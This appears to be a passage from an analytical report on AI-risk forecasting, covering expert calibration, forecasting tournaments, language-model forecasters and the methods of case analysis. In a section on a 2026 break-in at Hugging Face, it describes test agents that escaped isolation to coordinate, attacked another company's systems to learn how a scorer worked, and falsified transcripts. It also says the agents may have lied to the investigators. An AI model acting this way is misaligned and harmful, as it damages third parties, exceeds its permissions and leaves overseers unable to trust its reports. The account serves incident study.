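Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. The group also noted that the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not seem to have happened. Overestimating the pace of progress was unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

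The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the 2025 story. Three months earlier, their model had given this a probability below 4 per cent even on its most aggressive settings. They could not identify with any confidence where the model had gone wrong, and they now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027.

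Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they have moved too far. METR had not ruled out that much of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments, which a company would sensibly buy if its researchers were getting more done. He had earlier attributed the acceleration to AI making each researcher seven times as fast, but later calculated that, if that were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI systems. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and by his calculation their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

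The 2025 model's intermediate predictions are a better test of it than the date a superhuman coder arrives. An arrival in 2027 would not show that the model was sound, because one of titotal's six curves also passes Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027, and that curve assumes only that tasks keep doubling in length at the recent rate, with no further acceleration. A late arrival would not refute the model either, because Lifland's 80 per cent range in the preferred version ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. On the intermediate predictions, the forecasters were somewhat early about the general pace and possibly late about how much AI would speed up AI research.

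### Whether a journal would have done better

Cowen recommended titotal's critique in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). He had said for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he took the critique as vindication. Mowshowitz replied that this was peer review, since the forecasters had posted their work, a qualified stranger had publicly criticized it in detail, and they had paid him and fixed some of it. He added that most other claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

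A commenter on Mowshowitz's post replied that a journal would have arranged all this before publication, with independent, anonymous reviewers and an editor who could insist on changes. Most readers lack the time and training to check a simulation. They see pages of supporting analysis and assume the authors know what they are doing, and few will ever come across the critique.

The dates support the commenter's point, since almost a million people visited the website within weeks and the critique appeared eleven weeks after the launch. Its writer, titotal, had been happy to ignore the forecast until it spread so widely. The blogger dynomight, in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, estimated that forming an opinion worth having on the technical dispute would take at least a couple of weeks. Publishing the code also did not ensure that people checked it properly. *The practical value of flawed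 models* describes how its author ran the simulation and set the probability of the shrinking curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missed many of the problems that titotal found.

A journal might not have caught these errors. The forecasters say hundreds of people reviewed the scenario before it came out, though some saw only parts. A referee reading the write-up could have objected to the fixed 10 per cent, but would have had to read the code to find that the RE-Bench fit had no effect. Journals are also slow, whereas Lifland revised the model within five weeks. The episode supports Cowen's case for formal models better than his case for journals. Because the model was explicit, titotal could show which line was wrong, and the forecasters could later put the size of one mistake at nine months. A reader who thinks the scenario's story moves too fast has no comparable line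 to correct.

The same explicitness made the forecast look better supported than it was. One LessWrong commenter concluded that the authors had tuned the technical details to match their intuitions. Another defended the model as a check that the story didn't contradict reasonable assumptions, and thought nobody should have read it as the source of the dates. On both views, the main evidence was the judgement of some well-informed people. Lifland had hesitated to say so in a prominent disclaimer because he feared readers would dismiss the forecast as useless, but he added one in December 2025. The group might have done better to offer its $500 reward for finding errors before the launch, when few people had seen the numbers.

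## Expert judgement: how it is collected, tested and limited

AI 2027 based its dates mostly on its authors' judgement, and Carlsmith likewise relied mostly on his own judgement for the probabilities he multiplied. If models of AI risk often depend on someone's judgement, it matters whether anyone has checked how good that judgement is.

An expert's opinion becomes a tested judgement when someone compares the expert's earlier answers with the truth. A doctor who gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of recovery may have 30 years of experience, but the number is more credible if her hospital has found that about 70 in 100 of the patients she gave those odds recovered. Statisticians call this agreement between forecasts and outcomes calibration. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning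 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way of weighting experts by these two requirements, calibration and informativeness. Analysts have since used it for nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. The experts answer the questions that matter, along with some "seed" questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. A seed question for a volcano panel might be how many earthquakes one station recorded during a month of an old eruption.

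For each question, the experts give three values. They think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. Over 20 seed questions, the truth should therefore fall below a calibrated expert's lowest value about once, in each of the two middle intervals about nine times, and above the highest value about once. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. To calculate it, the analyst first measures how far the results are from the ideal:

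D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each interval and pᵢ is the share that should have. With *N* questions, the score is the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N*D.

Suppose every question has a plausible range of 0 to 100. Expert A typically gives 30, 50 and 70, while expert B gives 45, 50 and 55. The information score measures how much more concentrated each expert's answer is than an even spread over the whole range.

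| | Below lowest | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 |
| Expert B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.026 | 1.76 | 0.045 |

B's answers are three times as informative as A's, but the truth fell outside B's range seven times and outside A's twice. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives A 91 per cent of the weight. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score, and with a minimum of 0.05, B would have no influence.

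The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used with nine cybersecurity experts, structures how experts discuss and revise their estimates. Seed questions test the experts' judgement, but they have to resemble the real questions, and nobody can write good ones for a catastrophe that has never happened. Asking whether AI caused a catastrophe in each of the past ten years would barely distinguish between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, because the answer is always no. An expert who puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent would give a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and one who puts it at 0.01 per cent would give a 99.9 per cent chance.

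### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve on a simple survey. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts, including specialists in AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. FRI paid prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

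In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Catastrophe here means that more than 10 per cent of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
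| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and four months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they won't be shown to be wrong for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts could be explained equally well by a belief that the danger will come from AI systems nobody has built yet.

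Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane explanations. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because he doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed properly in comment threads. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests about whether argument can settle the question.

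Much of the disagreement between the two groups seems to be about what would happen after very capable AI arrives, and how soon, rather than about when it arrives. After the tournament, FRI asked some of the participants to assume that it arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the ratio between them fell only from about nine to six. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3 and 7 per cent. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

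The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Many of their differences came from broader views of how the world works.

It is also unclear whom the experts represent. A commenter under the announcement noted that 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Another commenter pointed to a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when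 they answered in odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought the wording would have affected experts and superforecasters much less. That is likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter.

### What happened to the short-term forecasts

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for a long time, so for questions beyond 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The theory is that careful people will converge on the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully too. The people who did best at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts as a whole.

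Hadshar warns against reading too much into the superforecasters' better results. They outperformed the experts only because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say, and were no better at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the forecasts on them could be scored against outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across this result and three benchmarks,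 the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or less per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Over all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Using them as seed questions for Cooke's weights would therefore make little difference to the estimate of extinction risk, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views on it.

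Experts continued to underestimate AI in later surveys. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. The record is mixed, however. Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, singles out one large underestimate, on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is one of the two benchmarks SaferAI uses to estimate uplift.

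### The current expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's headline figures are a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2 per cent chance by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines such a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, which today would be over 800 million people. The survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

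| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The resolved questions are more useful for weighting the rows of this layout than for weighting the forecasters. If AI keeps progressing faster than the panel expected, a reader can give more weight to the bottom row without deciding which expert has the best judgement about catastrophes, although the row itself is still untested.

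Estimates depend heavily on the threshold for harm. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and here the superforecasters were more pessimistic, at 70 per cent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, whose estimates gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. These estimates can be consistent with LEAP's 0.3 per cent because MIT counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or harms to society such as the collapse of democratic norms. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could meet that definition without causing any deaths.

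MIT also reported means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 0.1 per cent and the tenth says 30 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 3.1 per cent. The median describes a typical expert, but it would be the same if the tenth had said 1 per cent. Someone who has no idea which of the ten is right should use the mean, for the same reason as with Froolow's simulated worlds, although one careless answer can dominate it.

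A single panel figure also hides both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that these contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts. Asking more experts would make the median more precise but would reduce neither. Question wording also caused an error. The Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted one question, which was framed as a prediction of other people's later judgements, and revised its report after readers noticed, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. titotal published a full explanation of the mistake.

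### Language models as forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive, and their members get tired. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects similar forecasts from language models every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The dashboard shows the median.

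The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median forecast for the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, again with at least 10 per cent of people dying, is 0.01 per cent within a year, 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times that of the human experts. Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast for 2050, 1.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5 per cent. Given the median of 6 per cent, the other two must both have been between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent.

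The apparent fair amount of agreement among the four models does not count as four independent judgements, because the models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and learned from much of the same text. They can also find LEAP's published medians when they search the web.

AIRO is worth taking seriously because of AI forecasters' recent record on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. According to Epoch AI, its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. In July 2026, FRI announced that an AI system had reached parity with superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that FRI uses "parity" to mean that the difference is not statistically significant. Results from the forecasting site Metaculus are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*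 (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck, whereas a year earlier they had won by 20 points.

These results are impressive, but they come from questions that have already resolved, which don't include any global catastrophe. The systems tested may also not be the ones on the dashboard. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI systems matching top human forecasters are usually specialised ones built by forecasting companies, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

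He also describes weaknesses on questions that matter to AIRO. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else does. AIRO publishes these too. On the condition that AI abilities grow faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47 to about 0.67 per cent. Nobody yet knows how well current models make such forecasts. Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so within months.

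AIRO will build a track record on some questions. The models predicted that the best score on an index of AI capabilities would be 176 on 10 March 2027, which anyone can check on that date. But a coming year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence for the forecast of a 0.01 per cent chance over a forecast of 1 per cent.

### Three routes to a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI, and that all three fail. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise or to help with private decisions.

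People usually estimate risk from past frequencies. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group, or reference class, might change the answer by 20 per cent. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hopeless for AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these gives a frequency for building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

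A good theory can make up for missing history. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technology and governance. No comparable law connects small AI accidents to large ones, and none of the models covered so far supplies one.

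Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while the middle half of superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1 per cent. The AI experts' estimates therefore differed from each other by more than the two groups' medians did, and at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower estimate than the typical superforecaster. The written reasons were no more reassuring. Some participants speculated that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and others that it would look for resources in space and leave people alone.

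Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no record can show skill at estimating very unlikely events, so a forecaster with a good record still has to give reasons for such estimates. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. It takes so many because the penalty for forecasting 1 per cent for something that doesn't happen is only 0.0001, while the penalty for forecasting 50 per cent for a coin toss is 0.25, which is 2,500 times as much.

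The trillion comes from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A test of only rare events would be much more sensitive. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none happened. Such a test can therefore detect a general tendency to exaggerate small risks. The remaining objection is that a person who is good at estimating the risk of dam failures and coups might still be bad at estimating the risk from AI.

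Narayanan and Kapoor expect the estimates to be too high because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The figures on effective altruism meetups support this explanation much more for the tournament's experts than for its superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high forecasts, because anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens can receive an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. This is less of a distortion than it sounds, because the forecast with the best expected score is also the correct one for the forecaster to give. For someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent, that forecast is the mean, 0.505 per cent.

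### What a stated number commits someone to

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament's data before moving to Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves described a risk as "negligible" and argued that restricting AI development could increase the danger, which raises the question of how much. Readers also interpret words differently. In a well-known exercise, 23 NATO officers assigned widely different percentages to phrases such as "probably" and "little chance".

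She argued that numbers also let people see what they disagree about and what should change their minds. In an example adapted from hers, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. A worrier puts them at 10 per cent and 80 per cent. Both agree that such an attack would certainly come before any catastrophe. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe should rise a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, while the worrier's should rise only to 12.5 per cent.

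Hickman also thought it useful that a repeated survey might give a different answer, which Narayanan and Kapoor had treated as a fault. In December 2021, when newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. Their forecast rose to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th.

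Her case is stronger on disagreement than on accountability. The Ukraine question was settled within weeks, so forecasters could be embarrassed by the answer. For AI, she suggested trusting people less if they are consistently wrong about near-term progress, but the results from the tournament's resolved questions provide little support for using this test to judge views on long-term risk. The experts, who were more worried, predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, but across individuals, overall accuracy was almost unrelated to how much risk they saw.

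The two sides are also closer on policy than they appear in the exchange. Hickman thought that much of the value for policymakers lay in identifying events that might lead to a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of extinction estimates mattered less. Her reply does not show that 3 per cent is more accurate than 0.3 per cent.

### Rankings, inputs and the spread of opinion

Ranking the risks probably avoids some of the errors that make the probability estimates unreliable. The 2022 participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of each estimate reflects the person's general pessimism. Comparing one person's estimates with each other removes some of that effect. The superforecasters ranked AI as a likelier cause of extinction by 2100 (0.38 per cent) than nuclear war (0.074 per cent) or engineered pathogens (0.01 per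 cent). The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates for a somewhat broader kind of disaster were far higher, also ranked AI first, but he put engineered pathogens well above nuclear war. Rankings also depend on the question. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first, at 4 per cent, compared with 2.13 per cent for AI.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the size of the risk from AI, but Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing extinction risk. When the superforecasters later divided $50 billion for an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, they gave more to nuclear war than to AI. One possible explanation, according to FRI, is that they considered AI neglected.

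Expert judgement can also supply numbers that a formal model needs but no record contains. The questions should preferably be narrow, with conditions that researchers can test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. The increase is still a judgement, but researchers can test whether a language model has the ability that would lead to it.

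A model should use the full range of estimates where possible, because the median may hide a disagreement that changes the decision. In Jones's calculation, a society with γ = 2 that expects 10 per cent growth and no change in mortality should adopt AI if the risk of extinction is below 4.9 per cent. If we use the tournament's estimates for 2100 as that risk, society should adopt AI according to the estimates of at least three-quarters of the superforecasters and the median AI expert, but not according to those of at least a quarter of the AI experts, who put the risk at 12 per cent or more.

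## Case analysis: what incidents and precedents can show

Nobody can score the experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe yet, but AI systems have already caused smaller incidents. Case analysis is the close study of one or a few such events to find out what happened and why. Courts and air-crash investigators often reach firm conclusions about single events, so case analysis can provide more than anecdotes.

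### How one case can support a conclusion

Political scientists call their version of this method process tracing. Fairfield and Charman's *Formal Bayesian process tracing* describes it as inferring causes within a single case by weighing rival explanations against the evidence. In a "hoop test", researchers look for something that must be there if an explanation is true. BetterEvaluation's example is that a cause must come before its effect. Failing the test rules out the explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. In a "smoking gun test", researchers look for something that hardly any other explanation would produce. Finding it nearly proves the explanation, but not finding it barely weakens the explanation, because most true explanations don't leave such evidence.

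Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, puts both tests in terms of probability. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of finding it if the explanation is true divided by the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular employee leaked a document to a reporter.

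| Evidence | Probability if she leaked it | Probability if someone else did | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had access to the document | 99% | 20% | 5 | 1/80 |
| Her account emailed it to the reporter | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 0.8 |

A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. If she had access, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or 36 per cent, but if she didn't, they fall to about 1 in 700. If she had access, finding the email raises the odds to 1,000 to 9, or 99 per cent, while finding no email lowers the probability only from 36 to 31 per cent.

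The email is strong evidence only because it would be so unlikely if she were innocent. If several colleagues knew her password, the probability of such an email despite her innocence might be 2 per cent instead of 0.1, and the final probability of guilt would be 85 per cent instead of 99. Investigators therefore often learn more by ruling out rival explanations than by collecting more evidence that fits the one they favour.

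Most real evidence falls somewhere between the two tests. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) reworked an earlier study of how democracies tax economic elites, using explicit probabilities instead of the named tests. As with Carlsmith's premises, the probabilities are still judgements, but critics can dispute them one at a time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

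In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

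METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked. The explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers does badly on a hoop test, because they had worked out how to produce the answers about two days before the attack. They held back because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent, so some agents may still have wanted mainly to steal the answers.

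METR also concluded that the agents coordinated, and it found agents assigning work to each other. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. The agents might instead have arrived at the same plan separately, as near-copies of each other with similar tasks, but that would explain only similar behaviour, not a division of labour. Some agents also risked or ended their own attempts in order to get information that only the others could use. This is nearly conclusive evidence of coordination, since an agent working alone would have no reason to do it.

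METR believed it had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board, but was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Its analysis contained mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but they weaken the evidence just as the shared password does in the leak example.

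OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. Despite these problems, the finding about coordination is fairly safe because the messages are direct evidence of it. The finding about motive is weaker because it depends more on classifications that nobody had time to check in detail.

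### What the incident leaves open

A single case can refute the claim that something never happens. The agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems while taking a test that nobody had designed to tempt them into attacking another company. The investigation also gives a plausible account of the causes: impossible tasks, a way to communicate, enough time to run large projects, and a mistaken belief about the scoring. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot.

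The case doesn't show how often such attacks happen. If OpenAI launched 35,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 2 per cent of them, but that isn't the probability that an agent will attack someone, because most joined after others had found a way in. The 700 are therefore closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. OpenAI also supplied only transcripts that its searches had linked to the break-in or the message board, so they don't show how the other agents behaved.

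Collecting more incidents would not necessarily show how often they occur. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), its collection combines public reports, private reports from companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. The total would rise if companies disclosed more incidents, even if their AI systems behaved no worse.

The case also doesn't show how this behaviour would scale up to a catastrophe. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and the agents' actions give only mixed hints. One agent vetoed another's plan to email a real researcher, and another decided not to shut down Hugging Face's servers when it could have. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found none that tried to warn a human. An argument from this incident to human extinction would still need premises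 like Carlsmith's about more capable systems and people's ability to stop them.

The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

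### When nothing has happened

A record with no incidents is evidence too, but people often read too much into it. As keyhole surgery spread, some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died or even had complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pointed out that this did not mean the risk was zero. If a complication has not happened in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

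The rule follows from the fact that if something goes wrong with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An AI system with 3,000 clean trials could therefore still misbehave up to 0.1 per cent of the time, or 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

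This limit is not a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an old safeguard failed in 20 of 1,000 tests and a new one failed in none of 100. The upper limit for the new one is 3 per cent, so a company that treated this as its failure rate would keep the old one, which failed in 2 per cent of its tests. But someone who considered every failure rate equally likely before the tests would now expect the new safeguard to fail about 1 per cent of the time.

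The rule also requires the trials to be independent and the probability to stay constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. AI companies keep changing their systems, so the probability may change too. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 trials used an old version that never misbehaves, and only 100 used the new one. Even if the new version misbehaves 3 per cent of the time, there is about a 5 per cent chance that no trial shows misbehaviour. The limit for the new version is therefore 3 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. The rule gives no limit for an untested version. If the change was small, some of the earlier evidence probably still applies, but deciding how much requires knowledge of the system.

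The Hugging Face attack shows why independence between trials matters. Suppose 3,000 agents are tested in 60 batches of 50, and one agent's discovery quickly spreads to the rest of its batch. The test then has only 60 independent trials, so up to 5 per cent of batches could go wrong even if none did in testing. Testing the 3,000 agents one at a time would be no better, because it would miss any problem that arises only when agents communicate.

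### Arguing from other technologies

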